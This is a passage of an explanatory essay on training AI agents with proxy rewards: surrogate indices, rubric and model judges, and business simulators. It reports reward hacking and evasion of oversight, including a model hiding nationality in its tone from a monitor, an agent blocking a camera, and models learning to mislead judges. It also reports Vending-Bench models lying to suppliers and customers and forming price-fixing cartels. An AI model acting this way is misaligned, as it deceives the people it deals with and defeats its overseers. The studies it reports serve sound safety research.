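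### When the prediction becomes the target

Nobody designed the job training in Riverside to score well on an index. An agent whose reward is an index is trained to do that, so Goodhart's law applies, and the training can break both surrogacy and comparability even if they held when the developer built the index.

In the shop example, time on the site predicted purchases because interested people stayed to read about the product. An agent rewarded for predicted sales might send people to a page where the price is hard to find. They would stay for more than a minute, the index would assign each of them a 10% chance of buying, and sales would not increase. This violates comparability, because time on the site no longer predicts purchases as it did in the historical records. The agent might also write ads that annoy people who never click. That would reduce later sales in a way none of the early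 measures captures, which violates surrogacy. An agent can also increase engagement by deceiving people.

Errors of this kind do not average out as luck does. Suppose that the index gives an action its true value plus an error b(a). The average update then contains the additional term

E[b(a) × ∇ log π(a)]

which is not zero in general, because the error depends on what the agent does. Actions that the index overrates become more probable, and additional data from the same index only make the push more consistent.

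The error also grows with the number of options. If 1,000 texts would all sell equally well, and an index's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, the text with the highest score will look about 32% better than average. An index that is accurate enough to compare two texts written by a copywriter may therefore be useless for finding the best of 1,000. AdLlama's repetitive ads, which the reward model scored highly, probably had a similar cause.

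One workshop participant described a case of "metric gaming". In past experiments, people who were more active after 7 days were also more active after 60. A team then tries to raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

Hidden causes can bias an index even if nobody games it. People with a lot of free time watch more videos this week and are also more likely to be subscribers next year, so the index counts the effect of free time as an effect of watching. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that an index with this flaw overestimates long-term effects. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index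 for data with hidden causes. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, methods based on historical records often misjudged the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

### How surrogates have done in company experiments

Large platforms run thousands of A/B tests a year, most of them for only a few weeks, and some have checked whether the early results held up. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes such a check at Netflix, covering 1,098 variants of the algorithms that personalise the service. For each user, the researchers predicted the 63-day average of a measure from the same measure over the first 14 days. Launch decisions based on the prediction matched those based on the full 63 days in about 95% of cases.

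Most variants were not worth launching, which made 95% agreement easier to reach. Of the variants a company would have launched using the index, 79% were winners after 63 days, and these made up 65% of all winners. These three figures imply that roughly one variant in ten was a winner, so launching nothing would have matched the 63-day result about 90% of the time. The prediction was also easier because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

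The same data provide a better argument for the index. It never recommended a variant that was significantly harmful after 63 days. Because it finds 65% of the winners, Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to gain as much as it does from two-month tests, but the shorter cycle allows up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that speed is probably worth the errors, provided additional tests cost little and their gains add together.

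Experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, provide evidence against the assumptions behind the index. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 196 of them to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relation were linear, the effect of a change should have developed over time in the same way as the underlying measure, but it did not (p = 0.000023). The relation between early and late effects also varied between experiments. For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the 50 most similar experiments followed a significantly different pattern from the rest.

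Hartog and colleagues therefore propose predicting the late effect directly from the early effects in similar past experiments. On the DoorDash data, their method was more accurate than versions of the surrogate index that use the same averages. They could not compare it with the usual index because they had no records of individual users.

Their approach can also mislead when experiments are small. If chance puts more of the enthusiastic customers in the group that gets the new version, both the early and the late effect will look larger than they are. Across many small experiments, the two effects will then appear related even if none of the changes did anything. Sigerson and colleagues warn about this and describe how to avoid it by splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Hartog and colleagues assume in their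 theory that the experiments are large enough for the problem to be negligible.

Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely change direction over time, and that an early measurement of an outcome is often one of the best predictors of its later value. This supports training on early measures, but there are exceptions that matter for agents that write, including content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Neither the Netflix nor the DoorDash study followed users long enough to detect a reversal like Facebook's.

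Platforms' long-running experiments are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early when the effect is very large. Participants generally agreed that an index works only for changes similar to those it was built from, so one built from notification experiments could be badly misleading about changes to ranking. An agent that invents new kinds of text may, within a few rounds of training, produce text too different for its index to work.

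A developer can limit the damage by training on the early measures and checking each new version of the agent against the real outcome. In the shop example, this would take 224,000 viewers once per version, instead of for every comparison during training. The results would also show how the agent's own texts relate to sales, which the developer could use to re-estimate the index. This suits a platform with Facebook's traffic, but the Salesforce agent's emails led to only "dozens" of deals in three months. That is too few to estimate reliably what a reply or a meeting is worth, let alone to notice when that value changes.

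## The case for judging the decision instead of its result

A company that closes too few deals to work out what a reply is worth can still assess whether sending an email was sensible. In this approach, a judge scores each decision on what the agent knew or could have found out at the time, and ignores the result. The judge can be a person or another language model, and usually works from a process rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the agent read the customer's file and whether its claims about the product are true. The score can be ready within seconds, and it doesn't change if the customer's budget is cut the next day.

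### A good bet that loses

Suppose an agent can bet at even odds, winning as much as it stakes, on an event with a 55% chance of happening. The bet earns 10 cents per dollar on average, so the agent should take it. A grader who looks only at the result marks that decision wrong 45% of the time, and approves of the opposite bet, which loses 10 cents per dollar on average, 45% of the time. A grader who knows that the chance is 55% and judges the bets by it gets both right every time.

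The decision also includes how much to bet. John Kelly showed in 1956 that a bettor's money grows fastest in the long run if each stake is the fraction

f = (rp − (1 − p)) ÷ r

of the bankroll, where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked on a winning bet. For the even-money bet r is 1, so f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10% of the bankroll. The formula maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which measures compound growth:

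| Share of bankroll staked | Average growth per bet |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 0.50% |
| 20% | About zero |
| 30% | −1.6% |

If the reward were the profit in dollars, training would teach the agent to bet everything every time, because average profit rises with the stake. After ten bets, the agent would have a 99.7% chance of being broke.

Overconfidence does similar damage. An agent that believes the chance is 60% will stake 20% and gain nothing in the long run, even though each bet is favourable. Halving its stakes would bring them back to the best level of 10%. For this reason, Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only part of the amount given by the formula.

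### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can make such decisions for a whole season. Each agent received a bankroll and went through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season in order. On each matchday it saw the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, and could bet on either team, on a draw, or on whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet, which could be as small as a penny. It could write programs to analyse match records since 1993 and player statistics since 2008, but had no internet access. After each matchday it received the results and new data.

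The reward for a matchday is the change in log wealth:

reward = log(bankroll after ÷ bankroll before)

Over the season these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth, and Kelly's stakes maximise that sum on average. Grady and colleagues used it to score existing models, not to train them. Five models that were current in spring 2026 played the season five times each:

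| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

All five models lost money on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit, and 6 ended with nothing. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of 5.3%, so a bettor without special knowledge would lose about 5% of every stake on average. An agent that bet a penny each matchday would have kept nearly all its money and finished ahead of every model's average.

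The profitable runs show why Grady and colleagues did not rely on returns alone. GPT-5.4's best run started with £220 and finished about £75 ahead. One bet of £8.64 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, at odds of 10, paid £86.40, and without it the run would have lost money. Claude's best run started from a trial on past data that showed a return of 9,858%, because the program had already seen the results it was supposed to predict. Small stakes limited the damage, and the run ended in profit. Training on results would have reinforced the faulty trial along with the careful staking.

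A poor return is also ambiguous, since the data might not have contained any advantage to find. Grady and colleagues therefore asked people who had worked at quantitative betting funds to help write a rubric with 45 criteria and a maximum of 52 points. One criterion gives no points for ignoring Kelly's formula, one point for applying it in full and two points for staking only part of what it recommends. Others cover whether the agent made special provision for newly promoted teams, and whether it allowed for the fact that some strategies will look good by chance when many are tried.

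The opening match is an example of an error such a judge can catch. Claude's program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. Claude bet £17 on Burnley and lost. Anyone who follows football could have rejected the 40.1% estimate before kick-off, and would have been right even if Burnley had won.

The best average rubric score was 26.5%. A human with two years' experience building football models, who had a week for the task, scored 73.1% and made a profit of 5.1%. But the human's strategy placed only 39 bets, and by its own probability estimates it had a 38% chance of losing money.

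### How far the rubric and the returns agreed

Across the runs, Grady and colleagues found a moderate and statistically significant link between rubric score and return. The link with bankruptcy was clearer. About 55% of the runs that scored 0 to 5 points lost everything, compared with about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. They think this probably reflects the rubric's criteria on staking. The rubric was good for identifying reckless agents, but this doesn't show that it can be used to identify which of two careful agents has found better bets. GPT-5.4's most sophisticated run, which tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever was doing best, lost 32.9%, the worst result of the model's five runs.

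In a further experiment, which comes closer to using the rubric as a target, Grady and colleagues gave it to Claude at the start of three runs. The rubric score rose to 55.0% and the average return to −0.7%. This is encouraging, but Claude's five ordinary runs ranged from −44.7% to +21.5%, so a difference of ten percentage points in the average return could easily be luck. Claude also only read the rubric. Training on it for thousands of rounds would much more strongly reward any way of scoring well without betting well.

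### Approval for one step at a time

Many tasks consist of steps that make sense only together. Suppose an outreach agent first decides which leads to pursue and then writes to them, and its reward is the share of pursued leads who book a meeting. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with everything that follows, so the agent can learn to reject everyone except people who had already decided to buy, even though each rejection might look reasonable on its own.

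Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. When ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the first step of a task, it uses the sum of the rewards from then on:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA uses only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose purpose the overseer understands. In the outreach example, the overseer would ask whether each rejected lead really looked unpromising, and the later meeting rate would not affect the score for that step.

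Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three artificial tasks. In one, a small language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests.

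In another task, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the first model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its decisions almost always matched the correct answers in the data, and the second model did not detect the signal. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the score was about the best possible without using nationality.

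In the last task, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ended the game. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. Adding random errors to the approval meant that agents had to plan further ahead themselves to finish the task, but with moderate errors there was still a range of planning lengths at which they finished it without cheating.

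In the two language-model tasks, ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback, so the improvement came from keeping later rewards out of the training of earlier steps. None of these experiments had noisy results like a market's, however. They support judging decisions as a protection against incomplete measures, but they don't show how well it deals with luck.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will, almost by definition, achieve less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, and some of what it gives up may be valuable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who scored each move as it was played would have given it a low score. Silver and Sutton object to limiting agents to what overseers can recognise as good, but Farquhar and colleagues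 accept this limit in order to avoid harmful strategies that people also can't understand. They intend the method for later agents, such as one that is told to make a profit and discovers that it can earn money by sending ransomware. They do not recommend it for today's systems, where they expect developers to notice and correct most cheating.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge in the betting example knew that the chance was 55%, but real judges have to estimate it. If a judge believes that the chance is 48%, the good bet gets a bad mark every time. A grader who looks at results is wrong 45% of the time, but those errors cancel out over many bets. Judging decisions replaces these random errors with consistent ones, which the agent learns in training.

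A judge is likely to make the mistake of preferring decisions that sound prudent. A bet at decimal odds of 10 on an outsider with a 15% chance of winning loses 85% of the time, but it earns 50 cents per dollar staked on average, and Kelly's formula gives a stake of about 5.6% of the bankroll. A bet at odds of 1.05 on a favourite with a 90% chance sounds much safer, but it loses 5.5 cents per dollar on average. A judge who goes by the tone of the agent's explanation will probably choose the second bet. In outreach, the same judge might approve polite, thorough emails that nobody answers.

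A model that judges old decisions may also have learned their results in training, and its assessment of what was foreseeable will then depend on what happened. GPT-5.4 showed this kind of recall before the Burnley match, when it wrote that it remembered the real score, a 3–0 win for Manchester City, and that it had to rely on its program instead. The remedy is to use decisions made after the judge's training data ends, as developers do with forecasting questions.

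The agent's own account of its reasons is another weak point. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for Kelly's formula but never used it, then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. GLM-5 wrote several accurate reports on its own mistakes and kept making them. Both would impress a judge who read only the reasoning. Training on human ratings makes this worse, because it tends to teach models to tell people what they want to hear. MONA doesn't help with this, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, because flattery takes only one step.

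### Model judges in training

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, tried to get the benefits of both kinds of reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose Chinese shares from daily news. Its market reward, r, was the return over the next ten days, after costs, above that of a share index. A larger model judged whether the evidence supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the evidence. The average of these marks is a score s between 0 and 1. One version of the training used r + 2s as its reward. The other scaled the return:

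r × (0.5 + s) for gains, r × (2 − s) for losses

With perfect reasoning, a 4% gain thus counts as 6% and a 4% loss as 4%. With worthless reasoning, the gain counts as 2% and the loss as 8%. Simply multiplying the return r by the reasoning score s would let a model reduce its penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried simple multiplication, the judge's score averaged 0.711 on profitable decisions and 0.578 on losing ones.

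They tested the trained models on July to October 2025, in China and, without further training, in the US. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Reward in training | Return in China | Return in US | Judge's score in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.90 |
| Return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Return plus judge's score | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.96 |
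| Return scaled by judge's score | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.97 |

Training on returns alone made the reasoning much worse. The model kept choosing shares that did well, but the reasons it gave were increasingly made up. Adding the judge prevented this, at least as measured by the kind of score that the training had rewarded. It helped returns much less. In China, scaling by the judge's score earned about the same as training on returns alone, and in the US the untrained model earned more than all the trained ones. Four months of one rising market can't settle which method picks better shares, but these results give little support to the idea that better-argued decisions are also more profitable.

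The scaled reward also encourages risk. When the judge gives a perfect score, the formula multiplies gains by 1.5 but leaves losses unchanged. A well-argued gamble that gains or loses 4% with equal probability then has an average reward of 1%, although its average profit is zero. Larger gambles of this kind have a higher average reward.

Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed point and say longer training might have taught the model to fool the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that this worry is realistic. They used one large model as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then used the smaller judges to train other models on general requests that have no checkable answer.

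When the smaller judge gave its mark immediately, the model in training eventually earned close to the maximum from that judge, while its marks from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the smaller judge rubrics that the reference judge had written for each request didn't prevent it, although the rubrics did make the smaller judge more accurate on ordinary answers. For one untrained judge, they raised an agreement score with the reference judge from 42 to 61, where 100 is perfect. A judge that is accurate on the answers it was tested on can therefore still fail on the answers that training leads to.

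Models trained with judges that reasoned before giving a mark also earned high marks from the reference judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what the user asked. The same trick fooled a different model that judges a public benchmark, where the answers won about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Warning the reference judge about the trick did not stop it from working. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first, and somebody has to read what the agent writes.

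### Checking the judge against later results

Supporters of judging decisions reply that evaluating a plan is easier than inventing one, so overseers can approve strategies they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues add that overseers can ask for help, for instance by commissioning a research team, since approval during training doesn't have to be quick. This lets the agent learn better strategies, though probably still not a move like AlphaGo's.

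Flattery is less of a problem when the criteria concern facts that a program can check. Seven of the 25 KellyBench runs contained code for Kelly's formula that the agent never used when it placed bets. Comparing the stakes with the formula would reveal this, whatever the agent wrote about its strategy. A program can also check whether a trial on past data included the results it was predicting, or whether a price quoted in an email matches the price list. Such checks catch careless work, but they can't distinguish a good investment idea from a mediocre one.

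Later events can also improve the rubric. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training agents, argues for this in his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Mistakes are easier to recognise when one can see what followed, so several models can examine the records of past work, agree on where it went wrong and turn their findings into questions for a rubric. Judging new work with the rubric then takes few resources. Brown describes this method as effective but gives no figures in the talk.

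This seems to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' results. In a variation on the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as approval for the first step. The model soon learned to pass on nationality through its tone again. But in that setup, the agent could raise its own score by influencing the later steps. If a developer derives a rubric from old records and then leaves it unchanged, the agent has no such influence. The rubric can still reward whatever led to success in the past, including things the owner would reject, so a person should read each criterion before training starts.

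Checking a rubric against results also brings back the need for data. KellyBench has 45 criteria, more than the number of runs in its main test, so its returns can't show which criteria matter. The Salesforce agent's "dozens" of deals would be enough to check perhaps one or two criteria, and only if their effects were large. Its 2,400 replies would be enough to check many more, but a rubric that predicts replies has the same weakness as a reward for replies. The company would also have to vary the emails at random. Otherwise, if emails that answer a specific question are followed by more sales, the reason may be that people with specific questions are closer to buying.

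## The case for training in simulated markets and businesses

A company that closes only "dozens" of deals in three months could also try to make up for the lack of experience by training its agent in a business simulator, a program that tracks a company's stock, cash and customers and calculates how each of the agent's actions changes them. After the agent places an order, the program calculates the day's sales and moves to the next day. If a customer would take six weeks to leave, the agent sees the loss as soon as it has worked through six simulated weeks of orders, without waiting six real weeks.

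The program can also return to any earlier day and continue from there with a different decision. In the earlier example, the agent needed about 6,400 trades to tell trade A from trade B, because luck swamped the difference. A simulator can give both trades the same luck. Then A earns $22 and B $21, or A loses $18 and B $19, and the difference is $1 either way. In general,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

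and sharing the luck makes the covariance large enough to cancel most of the rest. In a business it doesn't cancel everything, because a busy week helps a shop with full shelves more than one with empty shelves. Reruns also solve the attribution problem. If a developer simulates a quarter once with a certain email and once without it, the difference in sales is the email's incremental effect.

For small trades, the price record already allows such comparisons. Backtesting, which means trying a trading strategy on past data, relies on this. But customers and suppliers respond to what the agent does, so somebody has to program their responses in a simulation.

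### Ninety days at a wholesaler

Bansal and colleagues built a simulator called SMB Bench to test whether agents can deal with consequences that take weeks to appear. For 90 days, a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. The model starts a new conversation every morning, so its only information about earlier days comes from its notebook and the company's records. It compares suppliers' offers and places orders. It can also switch on cover for an account, in which case the simulator buys anything missing from that customer's delivery at the local market, for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The score is the change in the value of the business over the 90 days.

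The model has to correct for sales lost while a product is out of stock. If a product sold 9 kg on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 9 × 16/8 = 18 kg. In some simulated quarters, a customer also cuts its orders by two-thirds after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. In others, customers react this way and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

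Each of six simulated businesses comes in a normal version, a version with reactive customers and a version with both problems. All three look identical on the first morning. Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models on these 18 tasks, which produced 859 valid runs, and compared them with a fixed buying rule. The rule estimates demand from the past 14 days, orders from the cheapest supplier with a buffer of a day and a half, and never changes. The table gives average profits per quarter for the rule and some of the models:

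| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Quarters with reactive customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

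Only the top three models beat the simple rule. A longer set of fixed rules based on wholesalers' usual practice earned $10,795, more than any model. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the simple rule in normal quarters, and its weakness showed only with the reactive customers. However, simulated experience costs money. At list prices, one quarter cost $213 with GPT-6 Astra, but only about $1 with the cheapest models.

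### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The team examined the notes and reasoning of nine models in 323 quarters with reactive customers. In 69 quarters (21.4%), the model linked an account's falling orders to its own short deliveries. In 12 quarters (3.7% of the total), it also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings. These figures understate how well some models did, because Gemini 4 Argon had covered every account by day 14 and GPT-6 Astra nearly every one, so they had few falling orders to explain. That doesn't account for Grok 4.7's result, since it made the link in 26 runs but didn't act on it in time in any of them.

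One Gemini run shows how an agent can find the cause. The agent covered two of its six accounts on day 2. By day 10, those two were ordering as much as before, while orders from the other four had roughly halved. The agent covered the remaining four that morning.

Comparing versions of the same business can also show whether an agent's beliefs respond to evidence. In both the normal and the reactive version of one business, Grok 4.7 wrote that there was no evidence that short deliveries reduced future orders. This was harmless in the normal version, but in the reactive version its unprotected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume.

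Models also failed to follow their own stocking plans. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. In another 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol noted after a shortage that it should buy more, but it raised its orders in only 8. Bansal and colleagues then replayed those episodes with the orders the models had planned, which improved the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A real company could not run this check, because the week would be over by the time anyone read the notes.

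### Training from saved mornings

Bansal and colleagues first tried to train a model on one small decision, how many onions to order. They scored each morning's order separately against the fixed buying rule. The score rose during training, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the improvement did not carry over to other businesses. Onions share trucks, storage space and cash with everything else, and the score rewarded large orders without accounting for how much of these they used. A developer can still choose a bad proxy when using a simulator, but the simulator reveals the mistake quickly.

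Copying good buyers also failed. The team trained a model to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs on the training businesses. When it took over on day 60 of a quarter, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts, mostly because it wrote malformed commands. It never beat the run it was continuing.

The method that worked better used the old runs only as starting points. The program replayed a run by one of the stronger models up to a morning between day 60 and day 85. Then Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model whose weights are public, finished the quarter four times. The reward R was 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't. The original and all four attempts had the same history and the same luck to come. Each attempt's weight in training was

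(R − average R) ÷ average R

If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a weight of +3 and each of the others gets −1. If all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that morning. In one case the original run had lost $3,632, and the four attempts lost $2,725, $2,883, $3,725 and $3,737. The first two, which had ordered more in the first three days and had fewer shortages afterwards, counted as successes.

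A reward in dollars did worse than the yes-or-no reward, although it seems more informative. An attempt that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. If one attempt crashed and the other three ended about $45,000 better than that, each of the three received a weight of about +15 (in thousands of dollars), even if it had done worse than the original run. Outputs grew longer, and the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100% to 69%. With the yes-or-no reward, the share was 94% from the same starting points. The two versions also calculated the weights differently, so the dollar reward may not explain the whole gap.

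After only 64 training attempts, the team tested the model on the sixth business, which they had kept out of training. The trained and untrained versions received the same written instructions, including advice to cover every account from the first day.

| Over 12 test quarters | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times it switched cover off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
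| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves on sales | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The trained model was no better at recognising the problem, but it kept to its policy more consistently. It is uncertain whether this made it more profitable, because the gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, giving a 95% range of roughly −$730 to +$3,700. On the fifth business, where the team had developed the instructions, the trained model's lead came entirely from one quarter that the untrained model failed to finish.

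If the true gain is this size, about 28 quarters of data per model would be needed to put the estimate two standard errors above zero. Collecting that data would take seven years in a real business, whereas in a simulator the main constraint is the cost of computing.

Protecting customers was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190. On average, the trained model held less than a day's stock, but suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver. Both versions still lost money, while GPT-6 Astra made a profit of $1,969 on the same business.

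### What models do to win

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs the best-known business simulator for language models. In Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices, and deals with failed deliveries and refund requests. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Inc. reported that Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,017. In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times the best of these scores.

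The instructions told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and several took this literally. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and to customers about refunds. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a model that told a supplier about a nonexistent lower offer and planned to dictate a competitor's prices by making him dependent on it for supplies. In other internal simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

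Opus 5 behaved similarly in the Arena, a version in which several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model once recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices or dividing up the products. It broke 11 truces with competitors, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six contests.

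Andon Labs was testing these models, not training them, but a developer who used the final balance as a reward would reinforce every lie that raised it. If a simulated customer comes back as usual the day after being refused a refund, the refusal saves money and loses no business. A real customer might go elsewhere or complain to her bank.

Even in the simulation, it is less clear how much dishonesty improves an agent's results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels but otherwise behaved much better than its predecessors, and scored lower. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. In the July contest, Opus 5 finished slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol despite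 its broken truces, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400.

### Shops with real customers

After the first version of the simulation, Anthropic and Andon Labs wanted to see how it carried over to the physical world. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how, in spring 2025, they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products and set the prices, while Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and employees repeatedly talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it announced an end to the employee discount, but it brought discounts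 back within days.

Andon Labs had the same experience elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly intervened, and that the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent offered customers credit that amounted to a loan at a terrible rate for the shop.

The second report on the experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the office shop improved when newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran it with better tools. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding an AI manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds.

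Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the best models on Vending-Bench 2 at the end of 2025, so the simulated and real results both indicate that it could run such a business at a profit. The confirmation is weak because the real shop still needed people to stack its shelves and get it out of trouble. For example, when an employee asked the agents for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, they were about to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters set out to get free goods, an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

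In the simulation, models refused refunds and deceived suppliers, whereas in the real office shop they gave away stock. The models and their instructions also differed, so the simulation may not explain these nearly opposite failures. But a programmer can easily simulate a customer who demands a refund, and would probably not think of one who proposes an illegal onion contract. Anthropic writes that simulations like Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

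Andon Labs has since opened a full shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April 2026 that an agent called Luna had received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It made early mistakes with staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, including too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). In SMB Bench, by contrast, all nine models whose behaviour the team analysed bought less than the fixed rule, and runs that bought less earned less. Learning to order more in SMB Bench would therefore have made Luna's over-ordering worse. Fortune (2026) reported that two full-time employees also look after the shop, so its profit or loss won't depend entirely on the agent.

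### Customers who exist only in the program

The main objection to training in a simulator is that the agent learns the simulator's errors. Errors about customers matter most, because a programmer can copy a price list or delivery schedule exactly but can only guess how people will react to something new. Cursor trained its coding agent on real sessions because users' reactions are hard to simulate.

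Suppose a kiosk buys a drink for $1, has always sold it for $2, and sells 60 a week. A developer builds a simulator in which customers buy 20 fewer drinks a week for every dollar added to the price. The simulator matches the kiosk's entire sales record, but real customers would buy 40 fewer a week for every dollar added.

| Price | Simulated sales | Simulated profit | Real sales | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
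| $2.00 | 60 | $60.00 | 60 | $60.00 |
| $2.25 | 55 | $68.75 | 50 | $62.50 |
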